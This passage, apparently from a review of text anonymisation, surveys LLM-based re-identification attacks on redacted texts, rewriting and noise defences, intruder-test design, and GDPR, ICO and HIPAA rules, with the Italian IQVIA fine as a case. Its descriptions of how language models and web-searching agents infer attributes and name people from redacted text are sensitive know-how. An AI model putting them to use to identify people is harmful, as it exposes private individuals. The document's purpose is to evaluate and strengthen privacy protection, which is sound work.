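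The attacker did not necessarily identify two-thirds of the people, because SPIA gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number, and a pronoun is enough to reveal the sex. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also makes recall misleading. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have seen them in training. The 33% is good evidence that masking leaves many facts readable, but it is not a reliable guide to how many people an attacker could name.

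The results for people other than the main subject are easier to interpret. Oh and colleagues ran the iterative rewriter on the judgments with instructions to protect the applicant. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, the protection rate was 47% for the applicant and 36% for everyone in the text, including the applicant. The rate for witnesses, relatives and officials alone must therefore have been lower still. Five of the six models showed a gap in the same direction. The pattern reversed in the online posts, perhaps because they are short and centre on their authors. For example, replacing "married life with Lisa" with a vaguer phrase hides both the author's marriage and Lisa.

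### "Very safe" clinical text

By contrast, Maier (2026) concludes in *The Text Beside the Image*, a blog post published on 12 October, that with enough detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". The preprint of the same name by Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) describes tests of 15 detectors, including rules, entity recognisers and eight language models, on 400 German discharge letters and on collections of court judgments, news and emails.

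They recommend combining 13 of the detectors and replacing whatever any one of them marks. On the German letters, this combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person's name. It also marked 13% of the words that were not identifiers in the letters and 38% in the emails. Requiring two detectors to agree would wrongly mark fewer words, but on the emails it cut recall for names from 99% to 83% and raised the number of names left visible from 152 to 1,816.

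The researchers then attacked the output. Each name had the same surrogate throughout the collection, so the most common surrogate might stand for the most common real name, but matching surrogate frequencies against a public list of names identified nobody. Another attack compared the words around mentions of people in different documents to find which mentions referred to the same person. It ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original emails and 0.9% of the time after redaction, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. Random guessing would be right 0.03% of the time.

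In the third attack, a language model was given a text with one mention of a person marked and had to choose the right name from ten. It was right 99.5% of the time on the original court judgments, where the name was still visible. Its accuracy fell to 11% with surrogates, close to the 10% expected by chance, but only to 34% with placeholders. Maier and colleagues suspect that the model remembered the judgments, and that a false name led it away from the real one. On the German letters, which are not public, accuracy was close to chance with both surrogates and placeholders.

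The study and the two benchmarks disagree less than their headlines suggest, because their attackers looked for different things.

| | RAT-Bench | SPIA | German letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Invented conversations about people drawn from census data | Real judgments and invented posts | Real discharge letters with invented names |
| Attacker | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Name frequencies, word comparison, gpt-oss-120b |
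| Attacker's task | Infer details that single the person out | Infer 15 kinds of detail about everyone mentioned | Recover the name or match mentions of the same person |

None of the attackers in the German study tried to infer a patient's age, job or town from the remaining text. Maier concludes that leaks come from identifiers the detector missed, and advises spending money on recall instead of on better surrogates. The attacks he and his colleagues ran support that conclusion, but they don't show that it holds for an attacker who uses phrases like "bell-founder" and "foundry fire", which would have remained in the text if no detector had marked them.

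The letters also made it easy for redaction to pass the test of matching people across documents. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, and discharge letters describe everyone in similar words. Even on the original letters, the attack ranked the right person first in only 2.7% of cases, so redaction had little to prevent. Maier and colleagues attribute the near-zero result more to the collection of letters than to the protection.

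The most serious gap is the dates, which made up 85% of the identifying words in the letters. The researchers left them in place and didn't score them. Maier and colleagues warn that a hospital needs to shift any dates it keeps in a release. No attack in the study used the dates, although a colleague who knows that Nora went to hospital on 3 March 2024 could look for a letter with that date. Even excluding dates, 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier that the system was supposed to replace, such as the name of a place or an organisation.

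The study is strong evidence that a hospital can now remove nearly every name from German letters if it accepts some damage to the rest of the text. It does not show that the patients are "very safe", because the test did not include an attacker who knew something about them.

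## Rewriting and adding noise instead of masking

Masking usually leaves phrases like "foundry fire" in place, but three other methods change the surrounding text as well. The table shows what each might do to a sentence about Nora.

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Original | The bell-founder burned her left hand in the foundry fire. |
| Iterative rewriting | A metalworker burned a hand in an accident at work. |
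| Misdirection | The pastry chef burned his left hand in the bakery fire. |
| Word-level noise | A bell-ringer scorched his right wrist at the smelter blaze. |

### Attack, edit, repeat

Iterative rewriting uses a language model's skill at guessing personal facts to find the words that give them away. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built it as a loop:

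1. The operator lists the attributes to protect, such as age, job and town.
2. An attacking model reads the text, guesses each attribute and explains which clues led to the guess.
3. An editing model receives the guesses and explanations, and removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
4. The attacking model reads the new version. The loop repeats until it can't infer any listed attribute, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed.

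Neither model sees earlier versions, so the attacker judges each draft as an outsider would.

The main test used 426 of the real Reddit profiles from the group's earlier work on attribute inference. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's redactor had masked them. Three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 lowered the figure to 45.3%, and five rounds lowered it to 41.6%. Five rounds without the attacker's explanations protected the writers less than two rounds with them.

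The remaining 41.6% overstates how much the text still reveals, because the attacker can guess some answers correctly without any clues in the text. After three rounds, the attacker still named the right country 46.1% of the time, but "United States" is a good guess for any Reddit user. It named the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure. The attacker also relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman.

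Fifty people rated samples of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for Azure's. They also scored higher for preserving the original meaning, at 0.73 compared with 0.47, but that score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

GPT-4 was the attacker in both the rewriting loop and the final test, so the headline result measures how well GPT-4's rewrites prevent the same model from inferring personal facts. Staab and colleagues tested other final attackers in an appendix and consider the result representative.

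### Replacing true facts with false ones

An attacker can still guess when a text is vague, and a guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for making the attacker guess wrong. Its loop also has an attacker and an editor, but the editor receives a false value for the attribute, such as "low income" for someone with a middle income, and adds hints that point to it. The loop ends when the attacker no longer guesses the true value.

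On 525 synthetic conversations, misdirection reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while iterative rewriting with the same small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-small, reduced it only to 43.2%. On 196 real Reddit posts, misdirection reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, and iterative rewriting reduced it to 40.8%. The false value accounted for most of the difference. Accuracy was 9.5% with the false value and 36.0% in an otherwise similar version of the procedure without it.

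The 7.2% figure is optimistic because the same model, Phi-3-small, guessed inside the loop, edited the text, and attacked the finished version. When other models did the guessing and editing, Phi-3-small's accuracy as the final attacker was between 13.5% and 15.4%.

An attacker who knows how the tool works can also learn from the false values. If an attribute has two options and the tool always picks the wrong one, the true value is the other. With three income levels, each text rules out one level. If the tool draws a new false value for every text, five texts by the same person rule out both false levels with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 94%. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can infer the true value from its absence. They suggest drawing from all the values, including the true one, so that the draw reveals nothing, but leave this for future work.

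A model that judged the output scored misdirection lower than iterative rewriting, 92.2 against 98.8 out of 100, partly because it counted the planted hints as invented information. Frikha and colleagues reply that the person who wrote the text wants those hints there. That is reasonable for someone posting under a pseudonym, but planted hints would be a serious fault in records from Nora's clinic, because researchers would count a foundry burn as a bakery burn.

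### Noise on every word

*Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at Amazon that doesn't require identifying which words are sensitive. The software adds a random vector to each word's embedding and outputs the dictionary word whose embedding is closest to the result. Smaller values of the parameter ε add more noise. In the paper's examples, "hockey" became "broomball" with a lot of noise and "lacrosse" with less, and could stay "hockey" with very little.

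The method satisfies metric differential privacy, the relaxed form that Preempt applies to ages. For any two input words *x* and *x*′ and any output word *y*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*,*x*′)) · Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*],

where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings. An attacker who sees "lacrosse" can't be sure whether the original was "hockey" or "football", but can be fairly sure that it wasn't "spacecraft". Feyisetan and colleagues say plainly that this is not a guarantee in the classical sense, and they designed the method for a setting where each user contributes one word.

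In the privacy test, an auditing program tried to tell whose search queries a system had been trained on. It succeeded every time with the original queries. At ε = 23 it scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and at ε = 52 it scored 0.98. With the most noise it scored 0.06, which means it ranked people in nearly the reverse order, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would score 0.94.

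The guarantee for a single word weakens quickly as a text gets longer. Under ordinary differential privacy with ε = 3 for each word, seeing the output for one word can change the odds between two possible originals by a factor of at most e^3, or about 20. For the ten words about Nora, the limit is e^30, or about 11 trillion. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) point out in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that this growth is hidden in the metric version. The distances between words add up along the sentence, so the overall limit rises while the quoted ε stays the same.

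The method also preserves a text's length and word order. Its guarantee therefore covers only comparisons between texts of equal length, and someone who habitually starts sentences with "today" will still start them with a word about time. Because the software changes each word independently, the replacements can hint at the original meaning when read together. "Bell-ringer", "smelter" and "blaze" are all wrong, but in combination they still suggest an accident at a bell foundry.

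Mattern and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific reviewers. They used one classifier to identify the author of each review and another to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Noise | Author, attacker trained on ordinary text | Author, attacker trained on noised text | Favourable or unfavourable |
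|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The method looked effective against the first attacker. The second attacker applied the public noise procedure to its own training data, as any serious attacker would, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Enough noise to hinder this attacker also ruined the reviews for the harmless task. A small model that paraphrased whole sentences did better, with 0.62 for the author and 0.40 for the opinion.

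A language model can also try to undo the noise. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) tested this on four word-level methods in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. They found that the model could infer some of the original meaning, and that its reconstructions were sometimes easier to attack than the noised text and sometimes harder, but always read better. They therefore recommend that data holders run the reconstruction themselves before publishing. As with Urania's summaries, this step can't weaken the formal guarantee.

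*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to characters instead of words and deliberately relies on a language model to reconstruct the common words but not the rare ones, which are more often sensitive. At ε = 5.5, the model restored about 70% of the non-sensitive words and under 20% of the sensitive ones. The method would probably hide "Tillbrook" well, but a model could repair "foundry" and "fire" because they are ordinary words.

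### A separate list for each person

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and colleagues tested all these ideas except misdirection against attackers with web search. They used their 53 identifiable interviews from the Anthropic dataset. Their own method, AURA, works in three stages:

1. **Decide what to protect.** A model with web search reads the interview. It starts from eight standard attributes, including age, job and place of birth, and adds any others that could identify this particular person. Another pass records what researchers would find valuable in the interview.
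2. **Find the risky words.** The iterative rewriting loop runs for up to five rounds. Software compares the result with the original and turns every changed stretch into a numbered gap.
3. **Fill the gaps.** A model writes four sets of replacements for the gaps and leaves the rest of the interview alone. Further checks measure how much an attacker can still infer, how many details remain too specific, and how much research value is lost. Privacy decides which version wins, and research value breaks ties.

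The table shows how many of the 53 interviewees each attacker still identified. To estimate usefulness, shown in the last column, Li and colleagues paired facts about who the interviewees were with facts about what they said, then counted how many pairs a judging model could still recover.

| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, list for each person (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
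| AURA, list for each person (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| Iterative rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 140 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

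When both used the same model and the same eight attributes, AURA and iterative rewriting protected people about equally well, with averages of 10.7 and 11 identifications. AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 12.7 points. The large improvement in privacy came from the longer list of attributes. The detailed one-off prompt, which also told the model what to preserve, left about twice as many people identifiable as the short one.

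AURA kept around 95% or more of the facts about what interviewees said. Most of the lost facts were about who they were, which matters less for research on how people use AI than for research on how nurses and lawyers differ. Human raters compared 122 pairs of original and rewritten passages and judged 86.9% of the rewrites faithful.

The noise results show that a formal privacy guarantee can mean little in practice. At ε = 10 per word, nobody was identifiable, but the text was no longer useful. At ε = 140, the guarantee is too weak to be meaningful, and any protection came from the damage to the text.

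### Escalating only when a guess is right

Running a large model over every text is wasteful when a light edit would do. *Guardian Agent* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for web browsers with five levels of editing: partial masking, heavier masking, typed placeholders, small edits by a language model, and a full rewrite. The tool first estimates the risk of sending the text from the kind of data, the recipient, the purpose and the site's privacy policy. It lets low-risk texts through, blocks high-risk ones, and edits those in between, starting at a higher level when the risk is higher. In one test, it let through texts bound for the site the user was visiting but blocked the same texts when the recipient was a data broker.

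A simulated attacker then guesses what the edited text conceals. If the original supports a confident guess, the tool moves up a level and tries again. Checking guesses against the original avoids unnecessary edits. For example, an attacker shown "[PERSON] going to [LOCATION] this afternoon" might confidently guess a coffee shop when the original mentioned a school, which isn't a leak. When Yang and colleagues switched the check off, the tool made heavier edits without improving privacy.

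However, the check can miss many correct guesses because it accepts only guesses that appear in the original or share a word with it. Someone who guesses Melbourne from a complaint about a "hook turn" is right, but the tool would ignore the guess because the post never mentions Melbourne. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely on the risk score to start sensitive texts at the level of model edits.

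They report "privacy" scores of 0.945 on court judgments, 0.944 on synthetic Reddit posts and 0.901 on synthetic records. Each score is the share of marked sensitive phrases that no longer appear in the output, so it resembles recall. Nobody tried to identify the people described. The measure is also unfair to some rival methods. IncogniText scored 0.178 on the court judgments, but it is designed to disguise an author's attributes, not to delete other people's names. All the methods ran on a small model with three billion parameters, on which iterative rewriting sometimes returned empty text.

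### The next attacker

A rewriting loop that stops when its own attacker fails leaves in the clues that this attacker couldn't use, so the failure is weak evidence that a different attacker would also fail. Li and colleagues could have reported complete success if they had tested only Gemini 3 Flash, which identified nobody from the interviews that AURA had rewritten with GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from the same texts.

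The list of attributes has the same effect, as RAT-Bench's results for iterative rewriting showed. AURA's search for extra attributes is a sensible response, but it finds only what one model classifies as identifying when it runs. Attackers also adapt to the defence, as the film-review classifier did and some reasoning models did in AgentDoxx when they detected contradictions between planted facts.

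Staab and colleagues say their method offers no guarantee against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. Li and colleagues say the same of AURA and advise publishers to test against several attackers. For the versions that used Qwen models, they kept all three final attackers out of the step that drew up the list. This makes the test better than most, though it can't cover models released later.

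### What the changes cost

Removing details can make a text much less useful to a model that works with it. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, both in their original form and with details replaced by numbered placeholders. They restored the original values in the answers before marking them. Scores fell by less than five points on many benchmarks, but GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on one that asks questions about supplied documents.

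Some questions became unanswerable. One asked what a rise in the euro from $1.36 to $1.40 meant. With both amounts hidden, the model answered that the euro had fallen. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with place labels, and the model chose the wrong answer. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help.

Placeholders that kept different names distinct reduced model performance much less than plain redaction did. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered placeholders and 0.52 with redaction. Truthfulness scores rose for four of the five models, perhaps because hiding a name also hides the misconception associated with it.

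Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models lose more performance, since Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and the weakest model lost 2.3. But the weakest model scored about zero on two of the benchmarks from the start, so its scores there could hardly fall. The scoring also seems wrong in at least one case, a printed medical example where the reference answer is C but the anonymised run received full marks for A. Small differences therefore don't mean much, though the drop on the document questions is too large to dismiss. All five models date from 2024, and the study didn't test rewriting.

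Rewriting avoids visible gaps but can add facts that were not in the original, with no placeholder to warn the reader. Even the placeholder tool made this kind of mistake in the same medical example, where it replaced "his wife" with an invented full name.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost under 3.5 cents per comment per round, so five rounds on a million comments would have cost less than $175,000. Newer models are much cheaper. Delay matters more in a browser. GuardianAgent took five to ten seconds per text, compared with 25 to 45 seconds for iterative rewriting and less than 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

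The rewriting model also has to read the original text, so it is safest to run it on trusted hardware. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, which an organisation can run on its own hardware, nearly matched GPT-4, and AURA worked as well with open Qwen models as with GPT-4.1. The list of identifying details for each person is harder to keep private. AURA's first stage searches the web to find out which details identify someone, so clues from the interview can reach an outside search service before rewriting begins.

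## Intruder tests and the legal meaning of "anonymous"

A publisher can test how well redacted text protects people by having someone try to identify them from it before release. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this the motivated intruder test. The result also matters legally, because whether data counts as anonymous depends on how easily someone could identify the people in it.

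### The regulator's intruder

The ICO's March 2025 guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes the intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, question people who know the person, and advertise for such people to come forward. Examples include investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation. If the data is valuable, its holder should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law.

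Intruders may also use personal knowledge to identify someone. The ICO gives the example of an employee who sees an absence statistic and realises that it refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. Nora's workmates, who know about the fire, would therefore be possible intruders. The ICO considers doctors and financial advisers less likely intruders because they must follow confidentiality rules.

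The ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious sources an intruder may use, along with press archives and genealogy websites. AI agents that search the web surely belong on the list too, since Li's attack on the interviews with scientists was quick and cheap.

Under the ICO's guidance, an educated guess at someone's identity does not count as a disclosure, even if it is right, because the intruder needs some certainty that the data is about one particular person. This exception covers lucky guesses, but hardly the confident answers of the AgentDoxx attackers, which were right 89% to 97% of the time. The ICO also says that masking is not an anonymisation technique on its own. The guidance has been under review since June 2025 because of a new data law.

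### People in the intruder's role

Mozes and Kleinberg (2021), in *No Intruder, no Validity*, argued that developers should test redactors with human intruders, because a tool with good recall can still miss a detail that identifies someone. They proposed three criteria: how well the software detects personal details, how much useful information the text loses, and whether people can still identify the subjects. To test the last, they suggested recruiting intruders online, letting them use search engines, and counting any correct identification as a failure. Their intruder has no private knowledge of the subject, which makes the test easier to pass than the ICO's.

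The two then put the idea into practice with Toby Davies in the *Textwash* trial. In the first study, 401 people each wrote short descriptions of a celebrity, a little-known person with a Wikipedia page, and an invented person. The software redacted the descriptions, and 366 other people each tried to name the subjects of ten texts, so each text had about three readers. In a second study, 200 people wrote only about celebrities, and 222 intruders tried to identify them.

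| Subjects | Texts | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, first study | 401 | 18.3% |
| Little-known people | 401 | 2.0% |
| Invented people | 400 | 1.0% |
| Celebrities, second study | 1,080 | 26.4% |

Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes concluded that Textwash makes detailed descriptions "practically anonymous", since the people in most research data are not famous. Their scoring makes Textwash look safer than it is. They compared the letters in each guess with those in the real name, averaged the similarity over all the text's readers, and counted the person as identified only if the average exceeded 0.75. If one reader names the subject and two give up, the average is about a third and the text counts as protected, although it would have failed under the rule Mozes and Kleinberg proposed a year earlier.

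Detective work also can't explain the 1% for invented people, because those people don't exist. Either the software missed the name or the letter comparison accepted a wrong one. The result for little-known people was only one percentage point higher, about eight texts compared with four. But the intruders earned a flat £1.50 for ten texts, so they had little reason to spend long on any of them.

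A human trial like this is no longer enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 later did far better than the readers on the texts of the second study. But the trial shows why somebody has to attempt the attack. Readers identified some descriptions of a celebrity every time and others of the same person never, yet the researchers found almost no measurable difference between the two kinds of text. The software had removed a slightly smaller share of the words from the descriptions that readers identified (21.5% against 22.9%), but the remaining words were no rarer.

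### Designing a test

Suppose Nora's clinic wants to publish 10,000 redacted notes. It could test them in seven steps:

1. **Name the setting and the attacker.** The clinic is planning a public release, so it should consider both a stranger with a web-searching agent and a colleague of the patient. A good result for a chatbot gateway would tell it little. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that over three-quarters proposed a method for every use of a language model, and that more than half did not discuss how it could fail.
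2. **Fix the background knowledge.** The stranger might start with nothing and the colleague with the patient's age, her job and the month of the accident. The clinic should write this down before the test, because the choice can decide the result, as it did in the infilling attack by Charpentier and Lison.
3. **Choose texts with known answers that the model has not memorised.** The clinic's own notes are ideal, since it knows who the patients are and the notes have never been online.
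4. **Measure what the attacker can do without the redacted text, and with the original.** The first figure shows how much is guesswork. The second shows whether the attack works at all. One attack on the German discharge letters mostly failed even before redaction, so its failure afterwards proved little.
5. **Let the attacker adapt and abstain.** The attacker should know which redactor the clinic used and be able to practise on its output. It should also be free to give no answer, as a real intruder would when the evidence is weak.
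6. **Count wrong identifications as harm.** If an attacker links a note about addiction to the wrong woman, she may suffer as much as the patient would have. The clinic should therefore report the number of wrong names beside the number of right ones. The ICO treats a guess about an identifiable person's income as personal data even when the guess is wrong.
7. **Repeat the test with newer models.** The ICO also recommends a new assessment when new attacks or related datasets appear, when the holder adds recipients, and when the purpose changes.

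The baseline in the fourth step needs as much effort as the attack because, as the Cliopatra study showed, a weak baseline makes the attack look more successful.

Researchers without access to private notes may have to generate synthetic ones. Ochs and Habernal explain how this could make a redactor look either safer or less safe than it is. It may look safer because synthetic texts can lack the links between a person's life and choice of words that an attacker would exploit. It may look less safe because the model that wrote the texts and the model that attacks them may favour the same common names, so some attacks succeed that would fail on real people.

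The clinic also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Under the ICO's guidance, a person can be identifiable without a name if someone can pick them out and act on it. The test should therefore record how many people fit what the attacker has worked out, as well as any name the attacker finds. RAT-Bench counts fewer than five matching people as re-identification. Grötzner and Tippe also use five, citing France's statistical office, and note that Hungary's uses a minimum of three.

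### How many texts

An attacker who identifies nobody in a small test may not have had enough chances. By the formula used above for Jathanna's gateway, no successes in 50 independent texts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. To exclude a rate of 1%, the clinic needs about 300 texts with no successes, or about 475 with one.

Even a good redactor would often fail such a strict test. If an intruder's true success rate is 0.5%, the chance that the intruder fails on all 300 texts is 0.995^300, or about 22%. The true rate must be about 0.1% for the redactor to pass three times out of four.

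The texts also have to be independent. Three hundred notes about 30 patients are closer to 30 independent texts than to 300, because an attacker who identifies a patient from one note can probably recognise her in the others. The texts should also be a random sample of what the clinic will publish. If staff choose tidy notes about common complaints, they will leave out unusual patients such as the bell-founder.

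Even a re-identification rate just under 1% could mean that almost 100 people are identifiable in 10,000 notes about different patients. A larger test can't determine whether that is acceptable, because it depends on what the notes reveal.

### Consent, disclosure and withheld data

A realistic test needs real private text, and the people described in it may not want to take part. The Textwash trial avoided this problem because the people described were either public figures or invented. The writers and intruders gave informed consent, and an ethics board at University College London approved the procedures.

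Ochs and Habernal asked their ethics board for permission to redact a leaked collection of documents and attack the result. They planned to publish the method and summary statistics, but none of the texts. The board refused because it considered research on leaked personal data illegal for a public institution without the consent of the people concerned, and worried that a successful attack could expose people in redacted texts already published. It also suggested using synthetic data.

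The researchers accept the legal point but dispute the second, since security researchers routinely publish attacks on encryption so that others can fix it. Publication would help people whose data hasn't been released yet, but the board was right that nobody can repair texts that are already public. A sensible compromise would be to warn the data holder first, then publish the method and success rates but withhold the names, the matched passages and the agents' search logs. The studies of Anthropic's interviews did roughly this, but withholding that material prevents others from checking the results.

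A data holder, such as a clinic, has better options than an outside researcher. It can check an attacker's guesses itself without giving anyone the answers, as Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court did for Nyffenegger and colleagues. It can ask patients to volunteer as targets, but those most afraid of being recognised would probably decline, so the test would understate the risk. The clinic should also run the attacking model on its own computers, although any web search during the test would still send clues to an outside company.

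### "Reasonably likely"

European law doesn't prescribe intruder tests, but a test should help show whether data meets the law's standard for anonymity. Recital 26 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, says that a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The assessment has to consider the cost and time involved, the technology available and how that technology is developing. Means available to people other than the data holder count too.

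An attack that took a skilled investigator several days in 2018 might have fallen outside this standard, but it is much harder to call the attack unlikely when an agent can attempt it for a dollar or two. Ochs and Habernal complain that the GDPR gives no further description of the attacker. Whereas designers of encryption plan for future computers, a data holder has to guess how ingenious an attacker the regulator will expect it to foresee.

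The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on part of this question in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), traces the dispute to the failure of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The SRB collected comments from former shareholders and creditors who might be owed compensation. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

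The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). Coded comments are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify who wrote them. But the SRB's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (2025) calls this a relative approach to data protection law. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, which has the same definition of personal data as the GDPR, so the reasoning also applies to hospitals and companies.

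Suppose the clinic gives pseudonymised notes to a university and keeps the key. The notes remain personal data for the clinic, which has to tell its patients about the university. They may be anonymous for the university, but only if its researchers have no reasonable way to find out who "the bell-founder" is without the key.

The argument is weaker for a cloud model behind a gateway. A company that processes data only on the clinic's behalf is a "processor", and under the ICO's guidance the data's status depends on whether it is personal data for the clinic, not for the processor. A clinic in the UK could not call its prompts anonymous just because the model's provider can't read the names.

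The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines take the same relative approach, and the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would write it into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This would help recipients more than publishers, since a clinic that publishes redacted notes and keeps the originals can always identify its patients.

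### A million patients in Italy

On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the standard when it fined the Italian subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million. The subsidiary held records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors and used them for studies, some for drug companies. It had replaced the names with codes and called the data anonymous.

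According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, a summary of the decision, each patient had one permanent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and vaccinations over the years. The records also gave the patient's year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that someone with reasonably available means could single patients out and potentially re-identify them. The data was therefore personal, and the company had used it without the required legal basis, proper information for patients or impact assessment.

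Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, an article for a training company, gives more of the Garante's reasoning. IQVIA relied on an assessment based on *k*-anonymity that had rated the risk as low. The Garante objected that such an assessment covers only some of the attributes, so a patient can still stand out on the others, a weakness of *k*-anonymity that Sweeney had conceded in 2002. The Garante also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not the company intends to use it. IQVIA also invoked the SRB ruling, but the Garante replied that IQVIA had designed the whole collection and so was not merely a recipient. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

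The database also contained plain identifiers for about 3,370 patients (0.34% of the total), with health information for about 3,080 of them. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and the extraction software did not remove them. If IQVIA had checked 300 patients at random, it would have had a 36% chance of finding no identifiers. It would have had to check nearly 900 for a 95% chance of finding any. A sample can't replace a search of the whole database for names and numbers that the doctors' systems already hold.

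It was the group's second such fine that year. In May, the French regulator fined IQVIA's French operation €5 million over two health data warehouses, one of them supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). The company had argued in that case too that its data was anonymous.

### Can useful text be anonymous?

Hennis reports that the Garante applied three tests to the data: whether someone can single out a person, link a record to other data about the same person, or infer something new about them. If any of these is possible, the data is not anonymous. The tests come from a 2014 opinion by the EU's regulators, and very little free text would pass them if they were applied literally. Nora's line fails the first test because the word "bell-founder" is enough to single someone out.

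Weitzenboeck and colleagues (2022), a group of lawyers and computer scientists, tried to apply the opinion to court rulings. Ochs and Habernal recount that the group assumed an adversary who already had the original documents, and had to remove so much that the rulings became useless. Courts and hospitals are obliged to keep their originals, and on this reading anyone who keeps the original text can never publish a useful anonymous version of it. *Can text ever be truly anonymized legally?*, a chapter for Norway's welfare agency, NAV, likewise describes anonymisation as complete and irreversible, and calls that a stringent requirement.

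The opposing view is that data can be legally anonymous if the risk of identification is low. The ICO states that data protection law does not require holders to reduce the risk to zero or to consider every theoretical possibility, and the EDPB's draft accepts an insignificant chance of identification. Weitzenboeck and colleagues themselves consider a risk-based reading closer to the purpose of the GDPR. The SRB ruling also supports this reading, because if the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, an original in a locked archive does not by itself make the data personal for everyone else.

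The risk-based view has the better legal support, and it makes the strict argument from the original document hard to defend. But most redacted text still isn't anonymous under the risk-based view. Agents identified people in Anthropic's interviews through ordinary web searches, without using any original. A short note about a common complaint could meet the lower standard, but a detailed interview about someone's career often won't. The strict reading is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it gives the correct result for many of the texts that people most want to share.

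### Two routes under HIPAA

American health law has a clearer test for clinics, but it gives patients somewhat less protection. Under its Safe Harbor method, a clinic must remove eighteen types of detail, including names, phone numbers, most locations and all parts of dates except the year. The clinic must also not actually know that the remaining details could identify the patient. The clinic would remove Nora's name, number, town and the day of the fire. Her trade isn't on the list. The last item covers any other unique characteristic, but most redactors don't look for one.

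The other route, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of the expected recipients identifying a person is very small, whether they use the data alone or with other information reasonably available to them. The expert must document how they reached that conclusion. Ochs and Habernal mention CancerLinQ, a collection of cancer patients' health records, as an example.

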